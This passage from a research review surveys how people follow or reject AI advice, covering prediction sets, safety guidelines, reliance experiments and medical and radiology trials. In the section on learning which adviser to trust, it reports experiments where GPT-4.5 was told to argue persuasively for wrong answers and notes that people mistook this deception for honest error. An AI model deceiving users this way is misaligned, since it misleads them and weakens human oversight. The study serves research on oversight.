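To see how much this matters, Ge and colleagues simulated advice to judges in Virginia, using court data that Stevenson and Doleac had analysed in a field study. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score to help judges identify low-risk offenders they could divert from prison. Ge and colleagues used 15,106 sentencing decisions from before the score to model how each judge decided alone, and 7,327 from 2003 and 2004 for the evaluation. They also modelled when each judge followed the state's score, and assumed the judges would follow other advice in the same pattern. The table compares the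 simulated results for 170 judges with each judge's decisions without advice.

| Advice | Judges whose decisions became less fair | Judges whose decisions became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The actual tool | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Most accurate advice | 54% | Few, if any |
| Most accurate advice that is fair by itself | 14% | 27% |
| Compliance-robust advice | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount | Few, if any |

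The judges whose fairness worsened most became less fair because they followed lenient advice more often for White defendants than for Black defendants. This pattern was statistically significant under every kind of advice except the compliance-robust kind.

The simulation is good evidence that realistic selective adherence can undo fairness in the advice. It is weaker evidence that robust advice would work in a court, because no judge ever saw that advice. The assumption that adherence would stay the same matters less here than for the other kinds of advice, since the fairness guarantee covers any pattern of adherence. A bigger worry is that the method tailors the advice to each judge and uses the defendant's race. Two judges could receive different recommendations about the same defendant, which would be hard to defend in public and perhaps in law.

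### Requiring a choice from a set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, restrict the person instead of the advice. Their system shows a prediction set, a short list of possible answers, and the person must choose one of them. The list comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's scores into sets with a known error rate:

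1. Run the classifier on m calibration cases with known answers. For each case, record 1 minus the score that the classifier gave the right answer, so that a high number means a bad miss.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and find the threshold that a share of about 1−α of these numbers do not exceed. With 120 calibration cases and α = 0.1, this is the 109th lowest number.
3. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the classifier's score is at or below the threshold.

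If X is a new case, Y its right answer and C(X) the set, then

1 − α − ε ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + ε.

With enough calibration cases, the designer can make the tolerance ε as small, and the confidence that the formula holds as high, as desired. New cases must resemble the calibration cases. Coverage is an average, so 95% could mean 99% in the easiest nine tenths of cases and 59% in the hardest tenth.

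The formula is an output guarantee, since it describes only the sets. Requiring the person to choose from them extends the guarantee to the final decision, but in a weaker form. In a share α of cases, the set omits the correct answer, so the person is certain to be wrong, and in the rest the person may still pick a wrong answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes one plausible user who treats every answer in the set as equally likely and picks at random. If the sets had 95% coverage and always contained three answers, this user would be right 32% of the time.

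The coverage formula doesn't rule out a set that contains both the right drug and a lethal one. A joint guarantee of safety requires every option in the set to be acceptable, which is often harder to establish than coverage.

### Whether restricting people helps

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the design with 2,751 participants, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Participants had to choose from the set in the strict version of the system, but in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and give any answer.

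The strict version led to higher accuracy across all competitive values of α. This is surprising, since the lenient version lets people correct the system's omissions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that participants in the lenient version found a right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same finding to justify restricting experts, because otherwise good results depend on the expert learning when to distrust the set. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "Other" option, because some people who gave wrong answers would probably have chosen another wrong answer if restricted to the set.

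The participants were online workers, not experts, and had no private information about the photographs. A doctor who knows something the software never recorded would lose more from being unable to act on it. The study therefore supports restriction for a task where the machine is more accurate and has all the information the person has, but many advisory systems don't meet those conditions.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to decisions that affect each other. In the study's game, 1,600 participants fought a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to deal with next. An AI agent scored the tiles, and the system blocked those that scored too far below the best. One setting controlled the cut-off, from allowing only the agent's first choice to allowing every burning tile, and the researchers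 used an algorithm to find the best setting from the results of play.

At the best setting, players with support scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone, so most of the improvement over unaided play came from the agent. Unlike the conformal sets, these sets have no stated probability of including the best action, so the results are evidence of better average scores but not of a safety guarantee.

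Restriction also requires software that can enforce it. A hospital's ordering system can block a prescription, but a display that only shows an instruction cannot stop a pilot from flying the other way.

### The harm from excluding a right answer

Some people who would have been right alone will be wrong because the set leaves out their answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how to limit it. They first assume that removing wrong answers from a list never causes a person who would have been right to make a mistake. The rate of harm is then

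H = P(the person is right alone and Y ∉ C(X)).

For example, suppose people are right 76% of the time and the set excludes the right answer 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the system harms 3.8% of decisions. The figure would be lower if the classifier mostly failed in cases that people also find hard.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it compares what one person did with what the same person would have done otherwise. An experiment can check a weaker version, which requires only that shorter lists containing the right answer make people at least as accurate on average. However, the weaker version gives only a range for the harm. The upper end adds every case in which the person is wrong alone and the list contains the right answer. In the example, this adds 22.8%, so the true rate could be from 3.8% to 26.6%. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the range was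 often wide in their data.

Under the stronger assumption, the designer can keep average harm within a chosen limit without first exposing anyone to the system. People answer n calibration cases without the system, and the designer counts the number of cases, h, in which a given setting would have excluded a correct answer the person gave. The setting is acceptable if (h + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the limit. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases, even if h is 0.

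In two datasets of people's answers to noisy photographs, every setting that actually restricted people caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A profession that gives special weight to "first, do no harm" would have to accept lower accuracy to reduce harm. Because the limit applies to the average across everyone, harm could still be concentrated in one group of patients or defendants.

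A less forceful design starts with the person's own list of possible answers and lets the AI revise it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) aims for an AI that rarely removes a right answer the person included and usually adds one the person missed. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to repeated exchanges. There, the AI's earlier revisions change what people propose later, so data collected in advance no longer describe their behaviour.

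The same concern applies to limits on counterfactual harm, which depend on how often people are right on their own. If people become less skilled after years of choosing from short lists, the original calibration will be out of date. The coverage formula doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the cases and the classifier.

### Hard and soft advice

When a machine cannot block a dangerous choice, its safety may depend on the person's cooperation at particular moments. In *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015) calculate which moments these are. They model the machine and the person as two players who take turns. The designer controls the machine, which has to avoid a set of unsafe states, while the person may do anything. The method is for situations where the machine cannot guarantee safety alone.

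One example is an assembly bench where a robot and a worker join parts and must never handle the same part at once. The designer can program the robot not to reach for a part the worker is holding, but cannot program the worker. It is enough to advise the worker not to reach for a part the robot is holding. A very cautious rule that assigns them different parts for the whole job is unnecessary.

The algorithm finds such advice by working backwards:

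1. Mark every unsafe state as losing.
2. Mark any other state as losing if every available move from it leads to a losing state.
3. Repeat the second step until no new states qualify.
4. Advise the person against every move that leads to a losing state.

After a person disobeys hard advice, neither player can avoid an unsafe state. If the starting state is losing, no advice can make the system safe.

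A person who follows only the hard advice can end up having to obey many prohibitions for a long time. The algorithm therefore looks for extra advice that reduces the long-run average number of prohibitions. This extra advice is soft, because ignoring it doesn't make the system unsafe.

In one of the paper's examples, the person has three possible moves on the first turn. The first leads to a part of the system where the person needs no further advice. The second leads straight to an unsafe state, so the advice against it is hard. The third is safe, but from then on the person must avoid two dangerous moves on every turn, so the advice against it is soft. If the person makes it anyway, the system switches to a new plan and gives the stricter advice now needed.

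The guarantee therefore holds however often people refuse soft advice, but a single refusal of hard advice breaks it. Tumova and Dimarogonas propose that the system should stop immediately when someone disobeys hard advice, but by their definition the guarantee is already lost by then. A designer can still use the list of hard advice to see where the safety case relies on obedience and where a physical barrier or automatic brake would be most useful.

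The method does not address whether people will obey. It measures how limiting advice is by counting forbidden moves, so one prohibition that everyone resents counts as less limiting than two that nobody notices. People may be most likely to disobey when obeying is burdensome, as sellers were in the pricing experiment. The 2015 paper is purely theoretical, with no case study or human participants.

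### How much automation a given person needs

Treating the person as free to do anything is cautious, but it can make a guarantee impossible. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, narrow the possibilities with a model of human behaviour. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as cars with driver assistance.) Their method has four steps:

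1. Simulate the person with ACT-R, a computer model of perception, memory and decision-making.
2. Feed the simulation many sequences of situations, and learn a simpler model with a small number of states from its responses.
3. Search for a strategy that keeps the whole system safe against every behaviour the simpler model allows. If there is none, either learn a more detailed model of the person or give the automation more actions.
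4. Test the strategy against the full simulation, and refine the simpler model if the test fails.

This method requires safety in every case that the model covers, unlike methods that aim for the best average result. It also lets a designer use less automatic control when the system has better information about the person. For example, if the car can detect an inattentive driver early, a small alert may be enough, but otherwise the car may need to brake by itself.

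The case study is a driver following another car on a single-lane road. The learned model of the driver has 13 states and 52 transitions, and it distinguishes four levels of time headway, the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed. The controller normally leaves the driver's choice alone. If the predicted headway or time to collision becomes too short, it issues a hint, which prompts the simulated driver to check the distance again. If the danger becomes critical, it overrides the driver and brakes. The search found a strategy under which the car never hits the one in front before reaching its destination. In a sample run, the controller braked several times when the simulated driver had chosen to accelerate.

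This guarantee holds only for drivers who behave as the model predicts. The learned model always responds the same way to the same sequence of situations, which real drivers do not. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied the loop that refines the model after a failed test, and no human driver took part. The emergency braking doesn't need the driver's agreement, so it would probably help even a driver whose behavior the model predicts poorly, though without the guarantee.

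## Laboratory experiments on when people follow advice

Designers who plan for refusals mostly have to make assumptions about how people respond to advice. Laboratory experiments can measure these responses, at least for simple tasks, because the experimenter knows which advice is wrong.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees advice and answers again. The design comes from research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that in this research, a "judge" decides what to do with an "advisor's" suggestion.

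Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, count only the cases in which the advice differs from the first answer, because someone who already agrees has no decision to make. From these cases they calculate two rates:

- Reliance on the AI: when switching to the AI's answer would have helped, how often did the participant switch?
- Self-reliance: when switching would not have helped, how often did the participant keep their own answer?

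Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). A person who guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5.

Users' accuracy after advice is a poor substitute for the two rates. If a system is right more often than its users, they can become more accurate by following its advice more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

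*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

A rejection rate of 80% is weaker support than it sounds for a safety case that relies on people to catch bad advice, because it leaves out the cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but it contradicted a person who was right in only about 13% of all cases. By these figures, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in more than half of the cases where it was wrong.

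Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates two explanations for low adherence to right advice. People may be bad at telling right advice from wrong, or they may be reluctant to take any advice. If f_r and f_w are the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice that they initially disagree with, then

discrimination: d′ = z(f_r) − z(f_w)

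response bias: c = −½[z(f_r) + z(f_w)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. When people follow right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice. Rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so both explanations apply. Under the theory's assumptions, someone with that d′ who compared one right and one wrong recommendation would pick the right one about 62% of the time.

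A lower c increases adherence to right and wrong advice alike, so catching more bad advice without losing good advice takes a higher d′.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests comparing results with what the person and the AI would each achieve alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. Bo and colleagues made a similar comparison on hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing advice that was right half the time. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice when one of them was right.

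### Learning which adviser to trust

Checking each of an adviser's answers is hard, so people may instead learn how reliable the adviser is. Jones and colleagues studied this in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each.

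In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
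|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the participant was right and confident | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the participant was right and confident | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: the participant was confident; AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: the participant was confident; human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

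An adviser's record mattered only when participants received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on the fifth conversation. The difference between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. Experiment 3 is a stronger test of feedback than the comparison between Experiments 1 and 2, because the researchers randomly assigned who received feedback in Experiment 3, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

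The final advice in Experiment 3 was always wrong, so the 67% does not show appropriate trust in a good adviser. Participants were initially 95% confident, on average, in a correct answer. With feedback, they were three times as likely to give it up if the assistant had been right four times as if it had been wrong four times. In Experiment 1, where about half of the final advice was wrong, assistants with a perfect record persuaded participants of a false answer in 96% of attempts.

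People therefore learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was overall, but not whether a particular answer was right. This protects them from an adviser that is usually wrong, but it could leave them more exposed to the rare mistakes of one that is usually right, such as a system with a strong output guarantee.

People could sometimes judge the argument itself. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. True claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones for participants who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point for those who were 50% confident. High confidence was still a weak safeguard, because 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that people often get wrong.

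A hint alone did not provide the benefit of discussion. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% against 42%), but participants who received no feedback were no better at resisting false hints than true ones.

Participants who received feedback noticed when an assistant was often wrong, but they could not tell that it was following instructions to mislead them rather than making honest mistakes. This weakens the argument that a person can act as a filter against an AI with hidden goals, because someone who mistakes deception for error may not be cautious enough.

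Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers recruited from the same pool of online participants. Across all five conversations, people agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%. On the final question, a perfect record greatly increased agreement with the AI, but its effect for human advisers was too small to distinguish from chance. The human advisers were amateurs who had to argue against their own answer about half the time, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an AI over a doctor or an experienced colleague.

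Experiments 1 to 3 used undergraduates at one American university. Experiment 4 had a broader sample of adults but always gave feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students. Participants had only five short conversations, all in one session, with an adviser who was trying to persuade them, and they got no bonus for right answers. A pilot or nurse who has used the same system for years may well judge it better. But professionals often get less feedback than these students did, because nobody finds out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

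### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier experiments tested more broadly whether people prefer advice from machines or from other people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm, even after seeing the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

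In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite of algorithm aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation. People were more likely to follow identical advice if it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts. This makes laboratory results harder to apply, because many advisory systems are for experts but most experiments recruit the general public.

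In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, people initially trusted the AI more than a human, but a record of mistakes reduced trust in the AI more. Even so, an AI that had been wrong half the time persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to be personal to them. Otherwise they prefer a human. One example from MIT Sloan is that people tend to prefer an AI's forecast of product sales. If this is right, a patient could reject good medical advice from software because it seems to ignore what is special about their case.

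Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a normal curve, a random person responding to AI would be less favourable than a random person in the comparison group about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Findings from 2015 may therefore apply poorly to people who now use AI every day. Aversion and appreciation also help predict only how much of the advice people will follow, not whether they will follow the right parts.

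### Why people ignore warnings

People who ignore warnings may be acting reasonably. Suppose that one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. The table shows what happens in 100,000 cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. The developer can truthfully say the system is right in 99% of cases, but about ten in eleven of the alarms its users see are false.

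Whether people should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a response prevents when the alarm is real (H) and how much it causes when the alarm is false (C). Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if 99H is greater than 999C, so H must be at least about ten times C. The ratio is far higher than that for a pilot who may be about to hit another aircraft, but it may be lower for someone who has to stop a production line to check a sensor.

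Someone who responds to one in eleven alarms at random, to match the share that are real, will catch only 9 of the 100 dangerous cases. People could safely ignore the false alarms only if they could tell which ones were false. Experience encourages people to ignore alarms, because doing so usually has no bad consequence. Bo and colleagues describe "alarm fatigue", in which users learn to ignore unfounded warnings, which also occurs in clinics.

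Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 9.1% even if the alarm caught every dangerous case. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe cases would raise the share to about half, but this usually means missing more dangerous cases. Suppose a stricter setting achieves this reduction but detects only 90% of dangerous cases. If people respond to 60% of alarms under the original setting and 70% under the stricter one, they will catch 59 of every 100 dangerous cases with the original setting and 63 with the stricter one. The stricter setting would then give the better joint result despite its weaker output guarantee on detection.

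False alarms should make people less likely to react when the alarm sounds, while misses should make them less likely to trust its silence, so that they keep checking for themselves. Checking takes effort but protects them. When misses are very rare, people have little reason to keep checking. In the example, only one silent case in 98,902 is dangerous, and most users would never encounter one.

There is less evidence for this distinction when a system gives advice on every case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with the help of a biased AI. Whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives did not significantly affect how readily participants followed it. However, a false negative in this task was an explicit suggestion that the patient was healthy, rather than an alarm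 that failed to sound.

### Which remedies improve discrimination

To help people tell right advice from wrong, researchers have proposed explaining the advice, showing the AI's confidence, making people decide before they see the advice, and warning them that the AI can be wrong. An increase in right decisions is not enough to show that any of these methods works, so it also matters how each one changes people's response to wrong advice.

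In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate answers based on the photographs and on the technical specifications.

Bo and colleagues tested three changes to an AI's advice with 400 participants: a standing disclaimer that asked users to verify the information, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. Participants answered LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

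| Remedy | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 9.9 → 12.3 |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 11.7 → 10.5 |
| Disclaimer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 10 → 27 |
| Disclaimer, jars | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 19 → 21 |
| Highlighting, LSAT | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | 10 → 14 |
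| Highlighting, jars | 80% → 80% | 61% → 58% | 19 → 22 |
| Unstated answer, LSAT | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | 10 → 21 |
| Unstated answer, jars | 80% → 45% | 61% → 45% | 19 → 0 |

The gap is a rough measure of discrimination. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because Mishra and colleagues counted all cases, while Bo and colleagues counted only initial disagreements. For the jars, "following" means moving more than halfway towards the advice.

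In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%. They significantly increased adherence to right advice, but rejection of wrong advice barely changed, and the improvement in the gap could easily be due to chance. The separate verdicts made people significantly more likely to follow wrong advice as well. People treated agreement between the verdicts as a reason to accept the advice, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved as if they had not seen them.

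Participants were still more accurate when they saw the separate verdicts, because the AI was right 75% of the time. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, seeing its verdicts would make them less accurate. Even participants who saw both the verdicts and the explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

Explanations may work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than solving the task. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions of explained advice and found no clear overall improvement in how well people told good advice from bad.

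**Displays of confidence.** Showing an AI's confidence can help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, because people can then check the doubtful cases, but it can mislead them when the AI is confident and wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did (partial η² of .12 and .03, a measure of how much of the variation each factor accounts for). Highlighting uncertain words in the LSAT questions mostly made people more reluctant to take any advice. Participants who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones.

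Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the advice is a form of "cognitive forcing", which deliberately interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Forcing methods may also be hard to keep in use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Leaving the answer unstated, as Bo and colleagues did, also forces people to think. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice relative to their first estimate, and the gap between right and wrong advice disappeared.

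Berger and colleagues go further and keep the person's judgement fully independent. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations that recombined real answers, this method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

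The improvement came mostly from accepting more of the AI's answers. When the second person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, compared with 34% for people who received its advice directly. But the second person also sided with it 53% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 20%. The ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by d′, rose only from about 0.43 to 0.48. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. The procedure is therefore a good choice when average accuracy is what matters, but not when the person is there to catch rare but serious mistakes.

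**Warnings about error.** The disclaimer in the LSAT task gave the best result in the table, since people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. This is weak evidence, though. Bo and colleagues compared each of the three changes with ordinary advice four times, once on the LSAT task and once for each of three definitions of following on the jar task. Only one of these twelve comparisons showed a significant improvement in the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04), which could easily be chance. They also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

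A warning is more informative when it appears only in unusual cases. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts for outliers. To give such warnings, the system must recognise when it is likely to be wrong, so the job of catching bad advice shifts partly from the person back to the system.

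The wording of a warning can also matter. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those told how often it was wrong followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, although the information was the same. They may have been better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, or just more sceptical of all of them. In the third experiment, participants who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

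Vicente and Matute also had participants classify 25 more images without the AI after the first 60 with it. Participants tended to keep making the AI's mistakes, though less so when they had been given warnings. Someone who overrides a system may therefore have already learned its errors.

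## Trials that measure the assisted decision

Whether advice improves people's decisions depends on how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, how often people and the system are each right, and whether they fail in the same cases. The most direct test of a joint guarantee therefore compares the system alone, people alone and people with the system on the same cases. The system's own score corresponds to the output guarantee, and the score of people without it measures baseline behaviour.

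Advice is worth giving if people do better with it than without it. Judged on accuracy alone, leaving the final decision to a person is worthwhile only if people using the system also do better than the system alone.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran this test with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

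The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models, GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), or to a control group (301). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also tested each model alone, giving it the full text of each scenario.

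| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

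People using the models were worse at naming relevant conditions than the control group, whose odds of naming them were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models themselves were right about the course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so their output explains part of that failure.

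### Where the right answers were lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. This loss occurs before participants have any good advice to reject. To find the causes, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

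The fall from 69% to under 34.5% happened after a relevant condition had come up in the conversation. Some of the fall came from participants refusing advice, but the advice was also mixed. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Someone who takes a wrong suggestion and leaves the right one has still followed advice, so part of the fall is over-reliance.

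Greater trust in the model would help when people reject its advice outright, but not when a symptom is missing or two-thirds of the model's list is wrong. A model that asks better questions could help with missing symptoms, and one that commits to fewer answers could help with inaccurate lists. A developer who saw only the final scores could not distinguish these problems and might conclude that people need to trust the model more.

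In the experiment, the chance of bad advice, e, depended on what people typed. The one-decision formula used earlier misses this because it treats e as a property of the system. Testing the models on complete scenarios measured an output guarantee for questions that real users do not ask.

Tests without human participants did not predict how poorly users would do. Some models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the human scores.

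Nobody in the experiment was ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms either more or less carefully. The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit.

Later evidence on this point is indirect. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT alone on 45 cases. The best version chose the right level of care 78% of the time. Newer versions were no better overall, though that comparison now leaves out the most recent ones. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), language models questioning simulated patients diagnosed 27% of 60 difficult cases, compared with 48% for resident physicians, and vague answers from patients misled the models. But Bean and colleagues' results are a good reason not to infer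 much about real users from simulated ones.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two newer agents designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment, in a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health. Their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This suggests that better design can reduce the problem of incomplete information, but the trial did not measure whether anyone made a better medical decision.

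### Radiologists who discount good advice

Experts know which details matter, so they should lose less in communicating with an AI system. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which experts didn't need to communicate with the system at all. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays in four settings: with the image alone, with an AI's probability for each possible disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

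The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced that of radiologists who were confident.

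An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two errors. In a simplified version of their model, a radiologist with odds o that a disease is present revises them to

o × L^b,

where L is how strongly the AI's prediction favours the disease and b is the weight the radiologist gives it. A b below 1 means that the radiologist underweights the AI, which the paper calls "automation neglect". The other error is in L. Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions rest partly on the same image.

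Suppose the radiologist starts from even odds, a faint shadow moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI's prediction rests entirely on the same shadow. The odds should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Giving the AI half weight (b = ½) leads to 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too confident. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still move too far in a particular case.

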